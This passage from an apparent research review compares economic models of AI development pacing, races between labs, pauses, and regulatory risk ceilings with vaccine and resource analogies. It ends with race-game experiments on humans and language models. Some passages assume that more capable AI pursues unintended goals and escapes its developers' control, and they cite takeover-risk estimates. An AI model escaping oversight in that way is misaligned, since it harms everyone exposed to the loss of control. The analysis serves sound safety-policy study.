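| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
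| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

In every column, the wait is longest when safety research reduces risk at a moderate rate. If research achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for a tiny improvement. If it works very fast, it removes most of the risk within a year or two. With a starting risk of 50 percent, the formula gives a maximum wait of 9.6 years, when the risk falls by about 7.6 percent a year.

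A more optimistic safety forecast can lengthen or shorten the delay. Raising the forecast rate of safety progress from 1 to 10 percent a year turns an immediate launch into a nine-year wait. Raising it from 10 to 50 percent cuts the wait to under four years, and the risk at launch still falls from 19 to about 3 percent.

Bostrom's finding about slow progress holds only where launching immediately is better than never launching. If the starting risk is above 97 percent, it is worse, so the planner waits however slowly the risk falls, and slower progress always means a longer wait. Discounting the future makes this case much more common, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the limit drops from 97 to about 44 percent. A planner who starts at a 50 percent risk then waits 142 years if the risk falls by 0.1 percent a year, 29 years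 at 1 percent and 11 years at 10 percent. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life today, the limit rises to about 72 percent.

### People who don't exist yet

These calculations count only people alive today. The main objection is that extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing, while a few decades of delay would do those generations very little harm. If the starting risk is 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI is 0.1 percent, a planner who cares only about whether humanity survives would wait about 38 years instead of 9.4.

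Bostrom doesn't dispute this. The paper leaves the interests of future generations for later work, and notes that Bostrom's 2003 article found that very long delays could best serve those interests if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. The delays in the table are therefore probably too short for anyone who gives much weight to future people. Giving priority to the worst-off people alive today favors shorter delays, since the old and the sick have less time to wait. Bostrom also says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

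### Slowing down at the end

Safety research may also speed up once there is a finished system to study. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, developers need five more years to build the system, during which the risk falls by 5 percent a year. If they then delay the launch, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that.

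With a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, as long as the two fast periods combined. If the planner could also shorten the five years of development, it would skip them and still pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" for this advice to develop quickly and then pause.

Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. When the planner is unsure how dangerous the finished system is, periodic tests raise the average pause in this scenario from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another scenario, where research stays productive for longer, they shorten the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15 to 17 percent. The planner benefits in both cases, because it can launch early when the tests go well and wait when they don't. But the tests are useful only if the people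 in charge are willing to act on bad results.

### What a month is worth to a lab with rivals

Bostrom's planner doesn't have to worry about being overtaken, but Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs competing during a takeoff period. The period begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed, each lab puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety, and the rest into serving customers. The period then lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

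The safety yield determines how fast safety research makes later systems less hazardous. In the baseline, a month of research removes 8.3 percent of the hazard of every later system, and a year removes about 64 percent. Delay also adds risk, because some of the danger comes from having a powerful system in use, and slower labs spend more months at each level of capability.

Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. At full racing speed, the extra knowledge lowers it by nearly 0.11 and the longer exposure raises it by almost 0.03. V is therefore about 0.083, or 8.3 percent a month.

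A lab accepts another month of delay only if V reaches a threshold. A racing lab that arrives a month earlier avoids a month of discounting, at r = 0.25 percent, and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize that makes up half of the industry's total value. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a one-year head start multiplies them by 2.5. When three labs are level, the better odds from arriving a month earlier are worth 2.5 percent of a lab's expected payoff.

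Speed is thus worth 2.75 percent a month to each lab. But when one lab slows down alone, the total hazard falls by only a third as much as when all three do. V therefore has to be three times as large, or about 8.3 percent, before a single lab will accept the delay. In general the condition is

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds (0.075 per month here), and π is the prize's share of the industry's value.

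Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so none loses ground to the others. The hazard reduction also counts in full, so the hurdle is just r, or 0.25 percent a month. The labs would then stretch the takeoff period from 18 to 69 months, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

This industry loses about 3 percent a year by waiting, close to the 2.5 percent that Bostrom's planner loses. In both models, a decision-maker without rivals may accept a delay of several years. Competition makes the safety progress needed to justify a delay 33 times as large.

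However, the 18 months is an input to the model, because Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. If a head start mattered half as much, the race would last 29 months and carry a 49 percent risk. If it mattered twice as much, the labs would put everything except the 5 percent for safety into research and finish in under 15 months, with an 81 percent risk. The model shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race of a given speed, but not how strong it really is.

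Restraint by one lab achieves fairly little. If one of the three adopts the common-rule pace while the others remain free to choose, the other two cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the same pace would achieve if it applied to all three labs.

### When better safety research speeds up the race

Gan then changes the safety yield and keeps everything else the same, including the strength of the contest. This comes close to asking what labs would do if they learned that safety research was going better than they thought:

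| Safety yield, relative to baseline | Risk if labs stay at 50% research | Research share racing labs choose | Risk in the race | Risk under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 4% |

With a yield 25 percent above the baseline, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept their old pace. But they raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent and finish about a month sooner, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. All three of the higher yields in the table still reduce the risk, but the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain.

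The labs speed up because better safety research leaves less danger for an extra month to remove. A month of learning at the start reduces the hazard by roughly the safety yield times the hazard still to come. In the baseline that is 0.086 × 1.39, or about 0.119. With the higher yield, the cumulative hazard at the old pace is 0.99, and the product falls to about 0.107. The hurdle is still 8.3 percent because the prize for getting ahead hasn't changed. The labs therefore speed up by putting more into research, until the danger has grown enough for V to meet the hurdle again.

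A lower yield also speeds up the labs. They then learn less each month, and the systems they use in the meantime are more dangerous, which cancels more of the benefit of delay. At three quarters of the baseline yield, V does not reach the hurdle at any pace, so the labs race as fast as they can. At half the baseline, Gan found no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same research share.

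Racing labs therefore move slowest when safety research works moderately well, much as Bostrom's planner waits longest when progress is intermediate. Under a common rule, labs also speed up when research improves, from 0.06 to 0.22 percent of computing power when the research yield rises by a quarter. But they start so slowly that the risk stays very low.

More safety effort has a similar effect. If every lab had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, the racing labs would put the rest into capability research and the risk would fall to 54 percent. A common rule with the same safety effort would lower it to 4 percent.

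### Why faster progress slows firms in one model and not in the other

Fudenberg and Koh found that faster safety progress generally makes it easier for firms to pace themselves, which looks like the opposite of Gan's result. In Gan's model, safety research lowers the danger at every speed by the same proportion, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it raises the safety threshold, so firms have a risk-free path and can move along it faster.

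Safety research that lowers the risk at every speed can lead a lab to develop faster. Suppose the prize is worth 115 if the lab develops fast and 100 if it develops slowly, and a disaster leaves it with nothing. If the risk of disaster is 30 percent at the fast pace and 10 percent at the slow one, the lab expects 80.5 from going fast and 90 from going slowly, so it goes slowly. If research then halves both risks, going fast is worth about 98 and going slowly 95, so the lab speeds up. It does so because the difference in risk between the two speeds has shrunk from 20 to 10 percentage points, while the extra reward for speed is still 15.

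The calculation changes when a lab can choose a safe path, because better research can reduce what the lab gives up by taking it. Suppose the prize is worth 100 at full speed, with a 10 percent risk of disaster, and 80 on the safe path. If disaster is worth zero, racing has an expected value of 90, so the lab races. If better research then lets the lab move faster along the safe path, raising the prize there to 95, the lab switches to it.

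The first kind of progress is like making every new AI system somewhat less likely to misbehave. The second is like establishing that all systems up to a certain capability are safe to run, so a developer that stays within that limit faces no further risk. Forecasts that "safety will be solved" in three years usually don't distinguish between the two, although they give labs opposite incentives. The models also differ in that Gan's labs each choose one research share for the whole period, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to each other as they go.

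### Pausing early or late

Bostrom's planner rushes through development and pauses at the end. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan uses the same takeoff scenario to study how a regulator might pace development, and finds that an early pause works better. If developers pause for 12 months at the start and move their research computing into safety, the risk falls from 75 to 15 percent. Later pauses reduce the risk less. With safety research at its usual level, a short pause that begins after about month 16 makes a catastrophe more likely.

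One reason for the disagreement is that in Bostrom's model, a system does no harm until somebody launches it. In Gan's scenario, a powerful system is dangerous for as long as a lab uses it, and by month 16 the current system is so dangerous that the pause adds more risk than it removes. The other reason is that Bostrom assumes research speeds up once the finished system exists.

Gan checked whether more productive late research would change the result. Tripling the safety yield over the takeoff period did not move the best date to start the pause. When half of the early knowledge also became useless for later systems, the best date moved to about month nine, and the pause cut the risk by 48 percentage points instead of 45. So the case for waiting until the end depends mainly on developers being able to keep a very powerful system at little risk.

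### Promises that have to survive bad luck

In the models so far, the decision-makers know how well safety research works, but a regulator may have to set rules before anyone knows. In Gan's example, the regulator promises that the combined catastrophe hazard of three companies will never exceed about 4.9 percent a month. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a foreign rival could have caught up by then.

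Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on the productivity of safety research, which Gan measures relative to the value fitted in the baseline scenario. The calculation goes as follows:

- Without any safety knowledge, merely running the final system would create a hazard about 57 times the ceiling. Research has to halve that hazard about 5.8 times.
- At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months. The whole reduction therefore takes at least 17.2 months.
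- The deadline allows 30 months: 18 for development at full speed and 12 of delay.

Since 17.2 is 57 percent of 30, no rule can satisfy both promises if productivity is below 57 percent of the fitted value. The real threshold is higher, because this calculation leaves no computing power for building the system.

Gan also describes a policy that works if productivity is at least 0.69. The lab spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so research that would have taken half of its computing power on the original schedule takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. If productivity is exactly 0.69, the remaining risk of catastrophe is 8 percent. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

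A regulator can't judge from the average forecast alone whether the promises are safe to make. Suppose one regulator is certain that productivity equals the fitted value, and another thinks it is equally likely to be half or one and a half times that. Both forecasts have the same average, but only the first regulator can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline, because at half the fitted productivity the necessary research takes at least 34 months.

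The same uncertainty has a much smaller effect on average risk. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause with ordinary safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent at the fitted productivity. If the risk without a pause is 75 percent in every case, the risk with a pause is 57 percent at half that productivity and 27 percent at one and a half times that productivity, an average of 42 percent. The uncertainty would therefore hardly matter to a planner who minimises average risk, but a regulator who has promised a risk ceiling and a deadline has to plan for the pessimistic case.

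If productivity turns out to be low, Gan's rule for enforcing the ceiling keeps the hazard down by delaying development, which takes 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. A rule that fixes how much computing power goes to research keeps development on schedule but lets the risk rise. In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, Gan's example of such a rule makes a catastrophe 5.4 percentage points more likely than developing at full speed would, because the labs spend longer with dangerous systems without learning anything from the extra time.

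Evidence that rules out the worst cases is valuable even if it doesn't change the average. A regulator who has to allow for a productivity of 0.69 can keep both promises only if customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If the regulator could rule out anything below the fitted value, the five-year loss would be about 4 percent.

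### How long a pause can last

A pause meant to allow time for a safety solution also has to last until the solution is found. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival countries, one of them six months ahead. Both stop improving their AI but continue safety research, so the gap between them stays the same. However, their computing power still doubles every six months, so a country that secretly resumes development can catch up faster the longer the pause has lasted.

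At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up. After a year it would need 8.6 months, and after two years only 5.7. This leaves the other country less time to discover any cheating and respond, so deterring cheating takes more monitoring. In the main example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries once the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause.

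That date changes a lot with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Cooperation is possible until |
| --- | --- |
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |

The limit acts like the developer's lead in the earlier discounting examples. If everyone knows that a safety solution will take exactly three years, a pause limited to 18.9 months will end before the solution arrives. If the arrival time is exponentially distributed with a mean of three years, the solution has a 41 percent chance of arriving during the pause. Extending the limit to 25.5 months raises this to about 51 percent.

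Gan calculates separately for each review date whether cooperation is possible. The calculation doesn't show whether two countries that both foresaw the agreement's end would keep to it until then. Both countries racing also remains an equilibrium throughout. Cooperation is possible for even less time when the rivals are more evenly matched. If the lagging country had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement would be impossible from the start at the baseline monitoring cost.

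### How much depends on the inputs

All three of Gan's models rely on the AI Futures Project's judgments rather than measurements. One of these judgments is that the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to 40 percent if outside assessors limited what each company could do. Gan derives the safety yield from these figures by assuming that such limits would work like a 12-month pause. A different interpretation of the same judgments would give a different yield.

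Gan also tries a much lower risk of 25 percent, which the forecasting group Samotsvety gave as the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The value of a month at full racing speed then falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent. That is still about seven times the common-rule hurdle, so racing labs go much faster than they would under a common rule. If the contest is refitted to the lower risk, a 25 percent higher yield from safety research still leads the labs to the same 61 percent research share, and the risk falls from 25 to about 20 percent instead of 19.

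Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of only 5 to 10 percent, and at that level the race in Gan's model can be explained without a prize for getting ahead. When the risk is below about 12 percent, labs would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize, because they discount the future and each imposes danger on the others. A very short takeoff also makes labs race harder. With the strength of the contest unchanged, they race at the maximum pace if the takeoff would last 9 or 12 months at the baseline research share, but put only 33 percent of their computing power into research if it would last 36 months.

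The 0.57 limit on productivity doesn't change with the overall level of risk, but only because Gan adjusts the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 4.9 percent a month while the full-speed risk fell to 25 percent, the limit would drop to about 0.35, and the regulator could allow for much weaker safety research.

The result for the agreement between countries is the most fragile. The month 18.9 date depends on payoffs and risks that Gan chose for illustration. With the takeoff scenario's own risks, a race is so dangerous at first that the leading country would rather let a cheating rival go ahead than race it. Its threat to resume development is therefore not credible for the first six months, and cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth so little that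 the agreement lasts only a few days.

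## Where the comparison with vaccines fails

According to the comparison with vaccines, AI developers who expect a safety solution soon have more reason to be careful, just as people who expect a vaccine soon have more reason to avoid infection today. The epidemic models support the claim about vaccines, under the conditions described earlier. Whether it extends to AI depends on how closely a handful of developers resemble a population waiting for a vaccine.

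Schnyder and colleagues assume that a free, perfect vaccine comes from outside the population and reaches everyone at once, and that the population is too large for one person to affect the outcome. They were writing about disease, so applying any of their work to AI is an inference, although research on AI races supports some of the steps in it. A looser comparison between AI developers and drug companies racing to make a vaccine fails for different reasons.

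### Developers help to set the date

In the epidemic model, a person who goes to a party doesn't delay the vaccine. But AI developers do much of the safety research themselves, and Gan points out that this research competes for chips with customers and capability research. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on the choices of developers and of the societies that govern AI, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of dice.

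If developers can bring the date forward, pacing has a benefit that distancing lacks. In Gan's scenario, each developer spends 50 percent of its computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety. A pause that moved all of this to safety would multiply the computing power for safety research by 11. If the speed of safety research grows with the square root of its computing power, as Gan assumes for capability research, a solution that was three years away would arrive in about 11 months. A pause would save much less time if safety research is limited more by a shortage of ideas or experienced researchers than by computing power.

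Pacing could also push the date back if safety research needs stronger models than developers have. Amodei thinks this was true in 2023, when slowing down to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. In the same essay, he calls today's models a "gold mine" of insight, so time spent on them would be useful. But a developer could accept all of this and still want to build more capable systems quickly if it believed that the next problems will appear only in those systems.

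A forecast can also delay the solution it predicts. Suppose developers hear that safety will be solved in three years, and each halves its safety budget because it expects to use the others' published work. Under the same square-root rule, solving safety would then take a little over four years. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would also slow safety research, by diverting time and resources from it and making it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. S(t) can still weight future payoffs in such a model, but the weights now depend on the developers' own choices.

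### Few players and a prize for the first

People in the epidemic model ignore the infections they pass on. A large AI developer has more reason to care about the danger it creates, because it would suffer from a disaster too. If three equal developers share the loss, each bears a third of the harm that its own speed adds. Considering only this difference, we should expect developers to be more cautious than the people in the epidemic model.

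The prize for finishing first works against this. People in an epidemic get no such prize for being the first to return to restaurants. Gan estimates how much the prize matters in a model of three labs. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, removing only the prize would close 91 percent of the gap in risk between a race and a common rule. If the risk is 25 percent, it would close 69 percent. The prize matters less if the labs already take the full shared danger into account. At the 25 percent risk, the prize explains 44 percent of the gap when its effect is averaged over the two possible orders of removing the prize and the labs' neglect of the shared danger.

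Those figures are based on the assumption that winning is worth a lot. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung (2025) doubts that the first country or company to build human-level AI would necessarily gain a decisive advantage. A developer who agreed would have less reason to race.

Large players also react to each other. In an epidemic, one person's caution makes another's less useful, which dampens the effect of good news about a vaccine. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, one firm's caution can give the other a reason to be cautious. Good news about safety might therefore have a large effect on two AI firms if it convinced each that the other was about to slow down, and no effect if it didn't. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such news, so this is an inference from their finding that racing and pacing can both be equilibria.

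The players may also be unable to wait long for a solution. The AI Futures Project, whose estimates Gan uses, puts the leading country four to eight months ahead. If the time until a solution arrives is exponentially distributed with a mean of three years, the chance of a solution within that lead is only about 10 to 20 percent.

### Danger that doesn't burn out

An epidemic ends even without a vaccine, so people only have to be careful for a limited time, but the danger from AI may not end on its own. Gan assumes that this danger grows as models become more capable, because a more capable model is more likely to pursue goals its developers didn't intend and is better able to escape their control.

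Gan also uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard comes from using a system of a given capability, and it adds up month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how much capability increases, not on how long the increase takes. A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard. People who stay at home during an epidemic can expect the danger outside to fade, but a developer that pauses can't count on that.

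This difference could make developers more or less cautious. An AI safety solution ten years away could still protect everything that came afterwards, whereas a vaccine that late would be useless against the epidemic in the model. A forecast's influence on AI developers should therefore weaken less as the predicted date gets further away. But the burden of waiting has no natural limit. If the arrival time is exponentially distributed with a mean of ten years, there is a 37 percent chance that the wait lasts longer than that, and few companies could plan for such a wait.

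### No trial for AI safety

In Pfizer's large COVID-19 vaccine trial in 2020, 170 participants fell ill during the period in which cases were counted, 162 of whom had received a placebo and eight the vaccine. Pfizer, its rivals and the regulators could all see from those numbers that the vaccine worked.

Nobody can test protection against a loss of control by counting disasters in a control group. Gan's list of possible rules for AI developers includes a minimum share of computing power for safety research and a ceiling on risk. To enforce the minimum, a regulator has to check how companies classify their computing. To enforce the ceiling, it has to know the hazard itself, which means relying on third-party assessors. Amodei also wants outside evaluators to confirm that companies have taken enough time to make their models safe. Both proposals depend on expert judgement, whereas vaccine regulators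 could count cases.

Experts can be too strict or too lenient, but in a race the lenient mistakes matter more. Suppose an evaluation has a 10 percent chance of approving a safety solution that doesn't work. If one regulator decides for everyone, the chance of a false approval is 10 percent. If three companies evaluate the solution independently and each may act on its own result, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 27 percent. A company that distrusted every test might wait longer than necessary, but its rivals probably wouldn't. The lack of an agreed test therefore reduces caution, because the wait ends when the most optimistic company goes ahead.

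### How good the vaccine forecasts were

Vaccine developers knew which steps remained and what would count as success, yet forecasts of the date were still wrong by several months. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 vaccine experts in late June 2020. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the experts tended to think the general public was unlikely to have a vaccine before the autumn of 2021, with the summer of 2021 as the best case and 2022 as a possibility. Britain and the United States authorised Pfizer's vaccine in December 2020, and all American adults were eligible by 19 April 2021, about ten months after the survey rather than the fifteen or more that the experts expected.

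According to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020), the same experts gave a median 40 percent chance that the first field study would not report a positive result. VoxEU noted that by mid-November Pfizer had announced results suggesting that its vaccine was as much as 90 percent effective. Together with the dates, this success suggests that the experts were somewhat too pessimistic, although one success doesn't prove that 40 percent was a bad estimate.

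US officials, who spoke of early 2021, came closer. CTV News reported President Trump's claim that the country could have a vaccine before the election on 3 November, but the first American authorisation came more than five weeks later. In October, the Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* (2020) rated the chances of a safe and effective vaccine as high but found significant uncertainty about development, approval and manufacturing.

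Many people were also wrong about which remedy would come first. According to Economics Observatory, antiviral drugs seemed more promising than vaccines at one point in 2020. Vaccination was under way by early 2021, but two effective antiviral pills were announced only towards the end of that year.

In the epidemic model, a forecast several months too late makes people less careful than they would be if they knew the true date, provided the vaccine arrives during the epidemic. Forecasters of AI safety have a harder task because there is no standard series of trials and no agreed point at which the problem counts as solved, so a narrow range of dates from them deserves less trust than the vaccine experts' range did. One pandemic can't show whether AI safety forecasts are more likely to be too early or too late.

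### Adopting the solution

Makris and Toxvaerd note that people waiting for a vaccine should care about when they can get it, not when somebody invents it. For AI, the gap between invention and adoption could be long. A vaccinated person is protected even if the neighbours refuse the vaccine, but a developer that adopts a safety solution is still exposed to any rival that doesn't, so the important date is when the last dangerous developer adopts it. If three developers each take an exponentially distributed time to adopt the solution, with a mean of six months, the last one takes 11 months on average.

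Developers may also have a reason to delay adopting a safety solution. Computing power spent on safety can't serve customers, and a solution that made systems slower or more expensive could send those customers to a less careful rival. People have less reason to be careful while waiting for a weak vaccine than for an effective one. By inference, developers have less reason to hold back before a safety solution arrives if they expect their rivals to adopt it slowly or not at all.

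### Systems already released

Unlike a vaccine, a treatment helps people who are already ill. Safety research in Fudenberg and Koh's model works like a treatment, though they don't describe it that way, because it eventually covers even systems that firms have already built.

Real AI systems probably differ in how easily they can be replaced. A company can replace a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) people have already downloaded. So a forecast that safety will be solved soon should presumably make developers more careful about publishing weights.

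The prospect of a repair doesn't always make people careless, though. Economics Observatory discusses the worry that antiviral drugs could make people less careful about infection (disinhibition). People had similar fears about emergency contraception, but a detailed study found that its availability didn't significantly change behaviour.

### Companies racing to make a vaccine

Drug companies seem a closer match for AI developers than the general public does, because there are few of them and the first to finish can earn a lot. But a vaccine is a remedy, whereas the AI that developers are racing to build may need one. A faster vaccine race can shorten an epidemic, even for people who buy from the company that finishes second, but a faster AI race brings the danger forward and may not bring a safety solution any closer.

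A vaccine company also needs regulators' approval before it can sell its vaccine. A company that cuts corners in a trial risks being refused approval, so competing on speed doesn't necessarily mean neglecting safety. In September 2020, nine vaccine makers publicly promised to seek approval only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The promise was easier to keep because regulators in their main markets wanted such trials anyway.

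Russia moved faster, approving Sputnik V on 11 August 2020 after early trials with 76 people and before the large trial that would test whether the vaccine prevented disease. An interim analysis of that trial, published in February 2021, put Sputnik V's efficacy at about 92 percent, but the government couldn't have known in August that the vaccine would work this well.

Sputnik V is a useful warning for AI because a government that wanted to be first also judged whether its own vaccine was ready. AI developers often judge whether their own systems are ready, too. But a bad vaccine would have hurt mainly the people who took it and public trust in other vaccines, while a loss of control over AI could hurt people who never used the system.

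The comparison with drug companies would fit better if AI developers were racing to produce the safety solution. Amodei hopes for something similar, a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. A vaccine maker can profit from better protection because it can use a trial to prove the benefit to buyers. Without an agreed test, an AI company with better safety would find the improvement harder to prove, and would probably earn less from it.

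### Selling before a substitute arrives

Another comparison, from resource economics, leads to the opposite prediction. An oil field owner who expects a cheap substitute has a reason to sell sooner. Suppose oil sells for 100 today, there is a 30 percent chance that a substitute will cut the price to 40 by next year, and the owner discounts at 5 percent. Leaving the oil in the ground pays only if next year's price without a substitute would be at least 133. If the chance of a substitute rises to 50 percent, that price has to be at least 170.

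Dasgupta and Stiglitz credit the extreme case to 1974 work by Partha Dasgupta and Geoffrey Heal. In that case, the substitute makes the remaining stock worthless, and its full arrival rate is added to the discount rate.

Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, applies similar reasoning to climate policy. If owners of fossil fuels expect greener policies to lower future prices, they extract more now, so a policy meant to reduce emissions can make them happen sooner, an effect known as the green paradox. A 2007 version of the paper includes rising subsidies for replacement technologies among the policies that could have this effect.

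Dasgupta and Stiglitz suggest a possible example from sixteenth-century England, where people cut down forests and then turned to coal. Expensive timber is usually thought to have led to better coal mining, but better mining, or the prospect of it, may instead have led owners to use up their timber while it was still valuable. Dasgupta and Stiglitz warn that the order of events doesn't show which caused which. A burst of AI releases just before a safety breakthrough would be equally hard to interpret.

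An AI company's lead is the asset that might lose value. For example, a company might be able to release a system now for a prize of 100, with a 20 percent risk of a disaster that would leave it with nothing, so releasing now is worth 80 on average. It could instead wait a year at a cost of 5 and release safely if AI safety is solved by then. Otherwise, it faces the same choice again.

If the company's lead is still worth 100 after the solution arrives, waiting is better when the chance of arrival within the year is above 25 percent. But suppose a published solution lets more cautious rivals enter the market, reducing the value of the lead to 60. Waiting is then worse whatever the chance of arrival, and the disadvantage grows as that chance rises. A higher chance of arrival makes waiting more attractive only if the lead would be worth more than 80 afterwards. The vaccine comparison therefore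 fits developers who expect to keep their advantage, while those who expect to lose it are more like the owner of the oil field.

The resource comparison has limits too. An oil producer can sell each barrel only once, whereas an AI company can sell access to the same model many times. *The Effect of the Discount Rate on Depletion of Exhaustible Resources* (Farzin, 1984) shows that a higher discount rate doesn't always speed up extraction. The effect depends on the size of the stock and on how much capital it takes to extract the resource and produce the substitute. AI development needs expensive data centres, so a company that discounts the future more heavily might hurry to release the systems it has but invest less in the next ones.

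### What carries over

| Part of the comparison | Does it apply to AI? | Effect of the difference on caution | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The forecast works like a discount rate | Yes, but developers can change the date | Either way | Method from Schnyder and colleagues; use for AI is inference |
| An early remedy makes it more valuable to avoid harm until then | Only if the harm is irreversible and the developer keeps enough of its gains | Less if either condition fails | Makris and Toxvaerd on vaccines; inference for AI |
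| Each player is too small to matter | No | More from the shared danger, less from the prize | Gan |
| The danger ends by itself | Probably not | Either way | Gan on the danger; inference on caution |
| A trial shows when the remedy works | No | Less | Inference |
| Everyone gets the remedy at once, for free | Probably not | Less | Makris and Toxvaerd on weak vaccines; inference for AI |

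## Experiments with people and language models

There appears to be no experiment in which players in an AI race wait for a safety solution. The closest evidence comes from experiments on racing, how games end, hidden danger thresholds, and news of a coming vaccine.

### An AI race with a random ending

In the game designed by Fernández Domingos and Han, two people each run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chooses safe development, which moves the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moves it one and a half. Unsafe development also earns more in that round, 2.4 points rather than 1 against a safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an unsafe one. The company ahead at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. If the companies are level, they split the prize.

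The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The loser faces no such risk, and the winner's setback doesn't harm it.

The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. They expected more caution at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but players chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time in both groups. Each person's appetite for risk, measured with a gambling task, didn't predict their choices.

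The unsafe share was higher, at 64 percent, in the group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. But the researchers added this group later, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two groups. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other personal characteristics.

The scoring may explain why a 90 percent maximum risk had so little effect. If the race lasts nine rounds and both players always play safe, they tie and each gets 59 points. If one player instead makes a single unsafe move, that player wins the whole prize with a 10 percent risk of a setback, for an expected score of about 99. A little unsafe development therefore raises the expected score by about 40 points, even at the highest risk setting.

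Players seemed to respond more to their rivals. Among players who were about level with their rival and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. But the association was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057) in a second model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout.

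The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is also weak. The effect of a player's position is barely significant in one version of the main analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory because they planned them only after their original hypotheses had failed.

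Chance determines when the race ends in this game, not when safety is achieved. The race has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round from the fifth onwards, so it lasts nine rounds on average. (The instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten.) When it ends, whoever is ahead gets the prize, but nobody's technology becomes safer. All the players also had the same forecast of when the race would end.

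Even so, the experiment suggests how the effect of a safety forecast might spread through a race. If players tend to copy a rival's unsafe moves, a forecast that makes one company less careful could make its competitor less careful too, even if the competitor doesn't believe the forecast.

### The same game played by language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* reports what happened when language models played against copies of themselves. The table gives the share of unsafe choices at each maximum risk, with the human figures starting from the second round:

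| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted more sharply to risk than any of these, almost always choosing the unsafe option at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human averages, but similar averages can come from different patterns of play. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds of every game into eleven common patterns, they found all eleven among the humans, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

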